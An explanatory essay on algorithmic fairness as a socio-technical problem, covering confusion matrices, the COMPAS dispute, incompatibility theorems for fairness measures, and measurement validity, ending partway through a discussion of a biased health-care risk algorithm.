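# Fairness as a socio-technical problem: how values enter data, models and measured disparities

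## What does it mean to call fairness a socio-technical problem?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether institutions treat people fairly when they use predictive models to make decisions. A predictive model is a rule, usually one that software has worked out from records of past cases, that estimates something unknown about a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will turn up in court. The field is a little over a decade old and includes computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, journalists and civil rights groups. Much of their work has gone into developing measures of fairness. The usual method is to compute the same rate for two groups, such as how often the model wrongly flags someone, and look at the difference.

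Calling fairness a socio-technical problem means that this procedure examines too small an object. A socio-technical system is a model together with the people, rules and institutions that build it, use it and live with its results. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in the often-cited paper *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, take the idea from science and technology studies, the social science of how technologies work in their settings. They give the example of a mobile phone, which looks self-contained but does nothing without network companies, a regulator, standards bodies and somebody to ring. The definition also needs to include people who only live with the results. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) finds that conventional socio-technical work underrated fairness because fairness concerns people who are outside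 a system but affected by it.

### A benefits office and its model

Suppose an office pays a housing benefit. Errors in some applications cause it to overpay, and it has too few investigators to check every application, so it buys a model to select which ones they check.

The model takes in features, which are recorded facts about each application: declared income, household size, months at the current address, and number of earlier claims. For past applications, the office also has a label, a yes or no for whether an investigator recorded an overpayment. Software uses the features and labels to fit a rule that gives any new application a score between 0 and 1. The office then sets a threshold, say 0.7. If an application scores above it, an investigator opens the file and the office holds the payment.

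To test the model, the office runs it on 1,000 old applications that investigators checked in full. Each application falls into one of four cells in a grid called a confusion matrix. The numbers here are invented.

| | Overpayment recorded (positive label) | None recorded (negative label) |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 60 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Model lets it through | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

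"Positive" means only that the label is yes. The base rate, the share of people with a positive label, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the model flags: 90 of 900, also 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label whom it misses: 40 of 100, or 40%. The choice of denominator often causes confusion. The 90 wrongly flagged people are 10% of everyone with a negative label but 60% of everyone the model flagged, so an official who wanted to reassure the public could cite the 10%. Overall accuracy is 87%, lower than the 90% a model would score by flagging nobody.

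IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing something similar, a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review, and that the department says staff will make all decisions. A month earlier, the department had told MPs that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to an answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate. The difference between a review and a fraud referral is what the institution does after the model scores a claim.

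### From a value to a number

Seven steps connect what the office cares about to the figure in its fairness audit, and someone has to make a decision at each one.

1. A value. The office wants public money to go only to people entitled to it. It also wants nobody entitled to go without. Somebody ranks the two.
2. A construct, meaning an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. Here it is "wrongful claim", and somebody has to say whether an honest mistake counts.
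3. A target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. The office picks "investigator recorded an overpayment", which is a proxy: a measurable stand-in for the construct.
4. Recorded data. Which years, which districts? Did investigators open files at random, or follow hunches?
5. A fitted model. The developers choose the features, the type of model and the kind of error that the fitting procedure tries to reduce.
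6. A threshold and an action. 0.7 or 0.8? And does a flag stop the payment, or prompt a phone call?
7. A measured disparity. An auditor chooses the groups to compare and the rate to compare them on.

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, express much of this problem as a series of functions. Let X and Y be the constructs behind the features and the label, and X′ and Y′ the proxies that end up in the data. A function r turns X into X′, t turns Y into Y′, and s draws the sample. The developers want to learn f_ideal, which maps X to Y, but they learn f_actual, which maps X′ to Y′. The function k computes the evaluation measures, and h takes the learned function, a new case x and any outside information z, and returns the real-world decision d. The fitting procedure determines f_actual, while people and institutions supply the rest. A fairness test that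 compares the model's output with Y′ cannot detect an error in t and does not examine h.

The right fix for an unfair model depends on where the problem arose. Suresh and Guttag imagine a hospital researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague's model for rating job applicants marks women down, but adding more women to the data changes nothing. More data helped the first model because its sample had too few women. It did not help the second because the labels were ratings given by people, and the added ratings came from the same source and reflected the same judgement.

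### A disparity is a number, unfairness is a judgement

Now split the 1,000 test applications by where the applicant was born.

| | Born in the country (600) | Born abroad (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label | 40 (6.7%) | 60 (15%) |
| Flagged | 60 (10%) | 90 (22.5%) |
| Wrongly flagged, among negative labels | 36 of 560 (6.4%) | 54 of 340 (15.9%) |
| Missed, among positive labels | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
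| Positive label, among those flagged | 24 of 60 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |

An auditor who reads the third row will report that innocent applicants born abroad are two and a half times as likely to be investigated, while another auditor of the same model who reads the last row will report that a flag is equally reliable for both groups. When base rates differ, it is usually impossible to close every gap at once.

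Each of these gaps is a disparity, a measured difference between groups in some rate. Whether a disparity is unfair is a separate question, which *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), the field's textbook, divides into whether it is justified and whether it is harmful. Its example is Amazon, which in 2016 used a data-driven system to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery. In many US cities, the share of White residents whose neighbourhood got the service was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon said that it had based its choices on cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. The textbook remarks that people would have been less upset if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. The disparity could be the same size in both cases, but the racial one might prolong a history of segregation.

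The judgement also depends on the action that follows from the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a score for the risk of reoffending that produces more false positives among Black inmates than among white ones. This seems unfair to the Black inmates if a high score keeps people in prison, but not if it brings them helpful services. In the benefits office, the gap between 15.9% and 6.4% seems much less fair if a flag means a missed month's rent than if it means a call from someone who helps with the form.

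A system can also be objectionable when the measured gap between groups is zero. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks readers to imagine that journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, a widely used American score for the risk of reoffending. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not yet committed.

### Three frames around one risk score

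Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness and justice are properties of institutions such as the courts or the labour market, not of the software those institutions use, so looking for them in the software is a category error. Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a black box, defined by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. This works for any property that depends only on inputs and outputs, such as accuracy, but by the paper's argument it leaves out the institutions that fairness is a property of.

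"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" makes the case using pretrial risk scores. When a US court first hears a criminal charge, a judge releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention. In many places, the judge sees a computed estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss a later hearing. In what the paper calls the *algorithmic frame*, a developer has features and labels for past defendants and asks how well the score predicts for new ones. Fairness can't be defined in this frame because the only standard is the fit between features and labels. In the *data frame*, an analyst also questions the features and labels themselves, and can add each defendant's race, compare error rates, or try to remove bias from the records before fitting the model. Much of the technical literature on fairness works in this frame. The *socio-technical frame* treats the judge as part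 of the system, so the output is the judge's decision to release, set bail or detain, rather than the score.

Judges' decisions can create a gap between groups even when a tool's recommendations have none. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, so its vendor can truthfully promise a gap of zero. If judges overrule 8 of the 20 recommendations in the first group and 2 of the 20 in the second, and detain nobody else, the court jails 12% of the first group and 18% of the second, a gap of six percentage points.

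The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two philosophers, Brian Hedden and Benjamin Eva, who hold that an algorithm can be fair or unfair in itself. Hedden presents calibration as necessary for fairness, meaning that among people with the same score, the share with a positive label should match the score in every group. If it doesn't, the same score is different evidence about people in different groups, even before a judge reads it. This challenges the strict version of the argument, on which a tool is never the right kind of thing to call unfair. It is a weaker objection to the practical version, because a calibrated score can still be used by the court described in the last paragraph. Researchers have not settled on either view. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), a review of 6,520 entries, found both technical and socio-technical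 conceptions of bias, often within one topic.

### Five traps

The overruling judge illustrates what Selbst and colleagues call the *framing trap*, the failure to model the whole system in which fairness should hold. Testing every component separately doesn't prevent this mistake. The teaching text *Science and Technology Studies* summarizes the problem as "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair". For example, suppose that each of two successive checks, on its own, would pass half of group A and half of group B. If the same people in group A pass both checks, but everyone in group B who passes the first fails the second, then half of group A gets through and no one in group B does.

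Programmers value code that works anywhere, so several research groups have built fairness modules that fit around any classifier. This leads to the *portability trap*, in which a module designed for one setting is assumed to be fair in another. In a résumé screen, a wrongly rejected candidate loses the chance at the job, while a wrongly accepted one takes up an extra interview. If a court uses the same module, a person who is wrongly flagged is jailed. The reasons for choosing a particular balance of errors in hiring therefore don't justify using it in court.

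The *formalism trap* is treating a formula as the whole of a concept that people also understand in terms of procedure and context, and still dispute. For example, a guideline of the US employment regulator treats it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. Computer scientists turned this guideline into a measure that they named "disparate impact". The measure captures only the first step of the legal process that Selbst and colleagues describe. After that step, the employer may show that its test is job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff may respond with a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused.

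Designers fall into the *ripple effect trap* when they ignore how a new tool changes the people around it. Criminal law recognises at least seven reasons to punish, among them rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score at sentencing puts a number on only one, the need to confine a dangerous person. Selbst and colleagues suspect that judges will give more weight to this reason because it comes with a number, but they don't measure whether this happens.

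The last trap is the *solutionism trap*, in which someone who starts from the technology and works outwards never asks whether to build it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a court that is worried about missed hearings. It can predict who will miss them and punish those people, or it can provide transport and child care.

### The remedies, in reverse order

Selbst and colleagues propose a process rather than a technical fix. They suggest considering the traps in reverse order, so that the first decision is whether to build a system at all. For the benefits office, this means first asking why overpayments happen. If applicants misread one question on the form, a clearer form might prevent more overpayments than any model.

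If the office goes ahead, it should expect two well-documented reactions. First, groups inside an organisation use new technology in their existing power struggles. When two otherwise identical hospitals installed CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in their ongoing struggle over who was in charge. Second, people change their behaviour when they are measured. The COMPAS questionnaire included a question about how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and arrestees probably learn to give a low number. Pilot studies can reveal some of these reactions before full use.

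Developers can avoid the formalism trap and still use mathematics, according to the paper. It draws on the sociologists of technology Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who observed that a design usually wins when an influential group declares the problem solved, which may happen long before it is. The paper therefore advises developers to ask whose problem a measure solves, and to treat the question as unsettled while other groups, above all the people the system scores, still have complaints. A right to contest results helps, which in court would mean a model that a defence lawyer can understand and a formal opportunity to dispute its result before the judge.

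"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" recommends avoiding the portability trap by writing down the use a tool was designed for and its limits. It gives the example of French engineers whose lighting equipment failed in West Africa because the designers had not considered how villages would share a generator or how people paid for electricity. To avoid the framing trap, it recommends that designers name the exact decision a fairness criterion covers, since deciding to detain someone is different from finding them dangerous.

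### Can anyone test a system that large?

If fairness is a property of the courts or the welfare system, then a test of fairness has to cover judges, investigators, local politics and the history of policing, and it is hard to see how such a test could produce a result. An engineer might reasonably prefer a narrow test that someone can run.

Selbst and colleagues concede much of this. They write that designing for every social contingency is impossible, and that including the entire network within the boundary would lose the benefits of abstraction. They propose drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, and stating which parts are included so that everybody knows what the guarantee covers. For the benefits office, the smallest such test adds the investigators and compares whose payments stop, and for how long, instead of whom the model flags. This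 requires more record-keeping than the narrow test but no new mathematics. The wider test is particularly worthwhile in anti-fraud work because examiners may rely too heavily on a score or favour familiar patterns, however good the model is (Ugale, 2026, *Bias in the Loop*).

Social scientists have already run tests of this kind. Narayanan cites a study of Kentucky, where risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practice more than other judges did. An audit of the score alone would not have found this. The general charge of untestability is therefore wrong, but whoever draws the boundary can still include only the parts that behave well. Stating the boundary makes that choice visible but doesn't prevent it.

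Narrow tests are still useful. Barocas and colleagues defend them as leverage, because people who claim discrimination name a particular firm or agency and ask for a change it could make. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) keeps them as one tool within broader solutions, but warns that even a perfectly designed model often can guarantee little about the full decision process. Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook and has since grown more sceptical, would use a fairness measure at most as a diagnostic that can flag possible discrimination in the wider system, and never as a constraint to satisfy. He worries about industries like hiring, where vendors of automated screening tools advertise the bias audits they have passed but, as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance.

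## Why can the standard measures of fairness not all be met at once?

The two auditors of the benefits office's model both calculated correctly, but they disagreed because one divided by the number of people with a negative label and the other by the number of people the model had flagged. Such measures are linked arithmetically, so when base rates differ between groups, making some measures equal across groups makes others unequal in all but a few special cases.

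### Four measures

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 in one table, most of which handle only one attribute at a time, such as race or sex. Four measures matter most for the disputes about risk scores. To write them in symbols, let Y be the label (1 if positive, 0 if negative), S the score, t the threshold and G the group, which is a or b. The model flags everyone with S > t. The expression P(M | N) means the share of people in N who are also in M.

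- Demographic parity, or statistical parity: the model flags the same share of each group. P(S > t | G = a) = P(S > t | G = b).
- Error-rate balance, or equalised odds: the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. P(S > t | Y = 0, G = a) = P(S > t | Y = 0, G = b), and P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = a) = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = b).
- Predictive parity: among flagged people, the share with a positive label is the same in each group. P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = b). This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV.
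- Calibration: among people with the same score, the share with a positive label matches that score in every group. P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s, for every score s.

Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but a score can have one without the other. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, everyone flagged in group a scores 0.9 and everyone flagged in group b scores 0.8. If the score is perfectly calibrated, a flag is correct 90% of the time in group a but 80% in group b. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser version of calibration that drops the final "= s". It requires only that a given score correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups, which suits a score that runs from 1 to 10 and isn't a probability.

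### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the American score for the risk of reoffending, became the field's best-known case in 2016. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. ProPublica kept only the people scored before trial and matched them with court records by name and date of birth. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, so ProPublica treated everyone above 4 as flagged. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although an arrest is only a stand-in for a crime.

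| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (positive label) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Missed, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

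ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants as lower risk far more often than Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that its test was equally predictive for both races, the comparison in the last row. Three other researchers, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, reanalysed the same data and found no predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the research institute where Bechtel worked. They argued for calibration as the test. In reply to the company, ProPublica repeated that about 60% of flagged people of either race were arrested again, and stood by its finding about the errors.

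Both calculations were right. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. They were 45% of all Black defendants with no new arrest, compared with 23% for white defendants. But they were 37% of all Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, compared with 41% for white defendants. So the same wrong flags look like a much heavier burden on Black defendants than on white defendants, or a slightly lighter one, depending on the denominator.

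ProPublica also ran a regression and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, gender, earlier crimes and whether they were arrested again. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the regression compares people with the same outcome, as the error rates do, while Northpointe wanted to compare people with the same score.

Changing the threshold does not equalize the error rates either. Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold was too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as flags, the false positive rate was three times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds.

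The exact counts may be unreliable because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important data error in the two-year files that ProPublica built. The conflict between the measures follows from algebra, though, so it doesn't depend on those counts.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova explains the conflict with one equation linking the base rate p, the PPV, the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR). Its derivation for a group of N people takes three steps.

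1. Np people have a positive label. The model misses a share FNR of them and correctly flags the other Np × (1 − FNR).
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. That makes Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags.
3. N(1 − p) people have a negative label. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate, and N cancels.

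FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any yes-or-no rule that flags somebody correctly, whether software or a judge applies it. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both groups, so if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too. The only exception is a rule that never flags anyone wrongly, because then both false positive rates are zero.

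In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. The model has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups. In group A, 500 people have a positive label and the model flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so there are 500 flags, of which 200 are wrong. The false positive rate is 200 out of the 500 people with a negative label, or 40%. In group B, the model correctly flags 120 of the 200 people with a positive label. It flags 200 people in all, 80 of them wrongly, so the false positive rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%. The equation gives the same results: 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B.

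An official who can't accept 40% against 10% has several ways to close the gap, and each opens another:

- The official can demand a false positive rate of 10% in group A while keeping flags 60% reliable. The model may then flag only 50 people wrongly and therefore only 75 correctly, so it misses 85% of the people in group A with a positive label.
- The official can raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, for instance by flagging some people at random. With the same 120 correct flags and now 320 wrong ones, a flag in group B is right 27% of the time.
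- The developers may find a more accurate model for group A, one that still catches 300 people but wrongly flags only 50. Error rates now match, but a flag is right 86% of the time in group A and 60% in group B.

In Broward County, the odds of a new arrest, p/(1 − p), were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If PPV and FNR had been equal for both groups, this difference alone would have made the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who were arrested again. The difference in base rates therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica reported.

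A gap in error rates can do harm even when it is unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which flagged defendants get a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who don't reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties then equals the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. At Broward's rates, if a flag added ten days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend about two days longer in jail on average than their white counterparts.

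### The same conflict without a threshold

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict arises even when a graded score is not forced into a yes or a no. They consider three conditions on the score: it should be calibrated in each group, people with a negative label should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people with a positive label. The last two are the counterpart of error-rate balance for scores.

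They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available features allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs only two straight lines. Let x be the average score of people with a negative label and y the average score of people with a positive label. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate p. Since a share 1 − p of the group averages x and a share p averages y,

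(1 − p)x + py = p.

For groups A and B, with base rates of 50% and 20%, this gives x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone with a negative label must score 0 and everyone with a positive label must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One solution gives everyone the same score, which satisfies every condition but doesn't distinguish between people.

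Better estimates can't resolve this conflict, because the theorem already assumes that whoever sets the scores knows the true share of positive labels for every combination of features. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem applies equally to human decision-makers. An agency that replaces its model with a panel of experts and asks them for probabilities faces the same conflict among the three conditions.

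Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, because it requires equal average scores and a calibrated score averages 50% in group A and 20% in group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result to every pair among the full-strength versions of three notions: scores have the same distribution in each group, scores have the same distribution across groups among people with the same label, and each score means the same thing in every group. When base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of them.

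Transforming the features beforehand so that they reveal nothing about group membership does not solve the problem either. Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ between groups, features that have the same distribution in each group, both overall and among people with the same label, carry no information about the label.

Developers can also try to create the exception by resampling the records until the base rates are equal, but this doesn't change the population the records describe. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data seemed to reach parity on the traditional measures. The researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from an audit study, a kind of field experiment on discrimination.

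### How much room is left?

These theorems rule out exact equality on several measures at once, but they don't show that narrowing one gap always widens another. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) used the COMPAS data to train their own model to predict new arrests, then adjusted its decisions to shrink the gaps between Black and white defendants. The table below compares the unadjusted model with versions adjusted by an existing method (middle column) and by their own method (last column). Gaps are in percentage points. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged people who have a positive label.

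| | No adjustment | Aiming only at equal flagging rates | Aiming at four gaps of 5 points or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% | 61% |
| Gap in share flagged | 28 | 6 | 5 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 27 | 4 | 3 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 19 | 3 | 5 |
| Gap in PPV | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Gap in false omission rate | 3 | 9 | 15 |

Aiming only for demographic parity also closed most of the gap in both error rates, but two other gaps widened and accuracy fell by one point. Holding four gaps near 5 points lowered accuracy by seven points, which is a lot when flagging nobody would be right for 53% of the defendants in ProPublica's table. It also made a low score much less reliable for one group than for the other. Jiang and Dobriban's method uses each defendant's race and randomly overrides some of the model's decisions, about 6% here.

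How much accuracy a model loses, and how much other gaps widen, depends heavily on which gaps an institution wants to close. On US census data with five groups, Jiang and Dobriban tried to keep the gaps in false negative rate, positive predictive value and false omission rate within 10 points. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap between groups in the share of people flagged doubled from 24 to 48 points.

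A formula in Smola and Smola's paper helps explain why the first adjustment sacrificed so little. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in the share flagged plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the gap in base rates times the difference between the model's true positive rate and its false positive rate. With ProPublica's counts, this minimum is about 3.5 points, while the actual sum was about 45. The formula therefore leaves room for much smaller gaps on these two measures, but COMPAS couldn't have shrunk them while keeping its flags about equally reliable for both races.

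Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic, arguing in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that keep every gap between groups within a chosen margin. With a margin of 5 points, they found workable combinations for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20. They then searched five real datasets, with outcomes such as exam results and loan defaults, for a list of people to select that would approximately satisfy all three measures. They found one for all but 3 of the 32 combinations of outcome and group.

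Fair lists were easier to find when base rates were near 50%. For long commutes in New York, base rates differed by more than 20 points between racial groups, but fair lists existed for up to 55% of the population. For a German exam in Ukraine, the gap was smaller, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, yet no fair list of any length existed. Fraud detection is likely to face the same difficulty because its base rate is usually low.

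Bell and colleagues' program had access to people's actual outcomes when it selected them, so the result proves that fair selections exist but doesn't show how to train a model to find them. Jiang and Dobriban's accuracy losses are a better guide to what a real model can do. Setting the margin also requires a judgement about how much disparity is acceptable. A 5-point margin treats false positive rates of 4% and 9% as close enough, though innocent people in one group are then more than twice as likely to face an investigation.

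In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined six common measures and found 12 combinations that can be met exactly but to which none of the other measures can be added: seven pairs and five triples. An institution can also apply one measure to its scores and another to the decisions based on them. Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates, as summarised in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). Under those conditions, a court could give judges a score that means the same for every group and still have equal error rates in its detention decisions. By Chouldechova's equation, those decisions would still lack predictive parity unless the court never detained anyone wrongly.

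Adding more measures to the audit doesn't solve the problem either. Smola and Smola prove that a model can pass any finite list of group comparisons and still fail another one, as long as the groups' data differ at all, even if their base rates are equal. But any statistical difference counts as a failure in this theorem, including differences that nobody would call unfair. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two well-chosen comparisons. So although the theorem gives good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, it is weak evidence that every certified model is unfair.

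### The testing researchers got there first

Researchers on educational and employment tests had already run into the same conflict, as Hutchinson and Mitchell describe in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018). Between 1966 and 1976, the test researchers wrote formal definitions of a fair test for different groups, discovered that some of the definitions were incompatible, and faced objections to defining fairness with numbers at all. By the end of the 1970s the movement had largely disappeared, leaving competing definitions, little clarity about when to prefer one over another, and no broad technical solution.

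The mathematics has become more precise since 2016, but it doesn't establish which measure of fairness to prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way of settling the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Smola and Smola suggest that courts may have most reason to balance error rates across groups, and employers to select each group at the same rate. That is a view about what courts and employers owe people, and their theorems would still hold if the two suggestions were swapped. Nor is there a mathematical reason for an official to prefer either of two options for groups A and B, where one gives false positive rates of 40% and 10%, and the other gives equal error rates but flags that are right 60% of the time in one group and 27% in the other. The official must still choose between them.

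## Who decides what the model predicts?

Every rate in the COMPAS dispute is calculated as if the label were the truth. If the label records the wrong thing, an auditor can calculate these rates correctly, find no gap between groups, and still miss the unfairness. At the benefits office, somebody chose "investigator recorded an overpayment" to stand in for "wrongful claim".

### From a construct to a column of data

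Social scientists have long faced this problem, because nobody can directly observe much of what they study, such as intelligence or political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies measurement modelling, a method from the social sciences, to algorithmic fairness. A researcher starts with a construct and operationalises it by specifying how to infer it from things that people can observe, which always involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation, and that developers overlook the mismatch because they treat the two as the same.

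Even measuring height requires assumptions, such as whether shoes count. The usual model of a ruler reading is ĥ = h + ε, where ĥ is the reading, h is the person's true height, and the errors ε are scattered evenly around zero, so the average of many readings gets closer to h. The model fails if the readings are heights that people report on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height there, but men do it more often and by more, according to research that Jacobs and Wallach cite. Collecting more profiles doesn't remove this error, and using them to compare men's and women's heights gives the wrong gap.

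Socioeconomic status is harder to measure. The simplest approach is to use income, which assumes that status and income are the same thing. An artist with large savings and small earnings then counts as poor. This approach also assumes that the recorded income is correct. Human Rights Watch found that the system for Universal Credit, a British benefit, miscalculated some claimants' income. It added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window, which started on a date that depended on when the person had applied. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window. The system then treated £2,000 as the monthly wage and set the benefit too low.

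### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach call this test–retest reliability, and they point out that checking for it would have exposed the Universal Credit error. In the example above, moving the window forward by one day halves the measured income, although the claimant's job hasn't changed.

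Their other example is the value-added model, which many American school districts use to score teachers by changes in their students' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Clifford's teaching is very unlikely to have improved that much, so the score probably reflected something else.

A measurement can also be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the intended construct, and Jacobs and Wallach divide this validity into seven aspects.

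| Aspect | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A jump from 6 to 96 does not. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and only that? | Test results cover only part of what makes a teacher effective. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with well-validated measures of the same construct? | The teacher Sarah Wysocki got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. |
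| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs by accident? | A measure of social status that tracked gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | A person's height should help to predict their weight. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | People of lower status tend to be less healthy, but students from rich families have low incomes and good health. |
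| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it, and is that acceptable? | Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. |

None of the seven kinds of validity has a fixed threshold. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that someone has to argue for, and the evidence is often open to more than one reading. For example, one widely used value-added model gave consistently lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white students, poorer students and students learning English. This could be because more effective teachers avoided those schools. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflected existing inequalities, but the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Agreement between measures can also be misleading, since two risk scores may agree only because both rely on arrests.

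These checks differ from developers' usual test of a model, which measures how well it predicts labels that weren't used in training. A model can do very well on that test even when its label is a poor measure of the construct.

### When cost stood in for need

This happened on a large scale in American health care. Hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used products. Outside researchers rarely see how commercial software works, but this team had the product's inputs, its scores,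 the quantity it was built to predict and the patients' later health records.

Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

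Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

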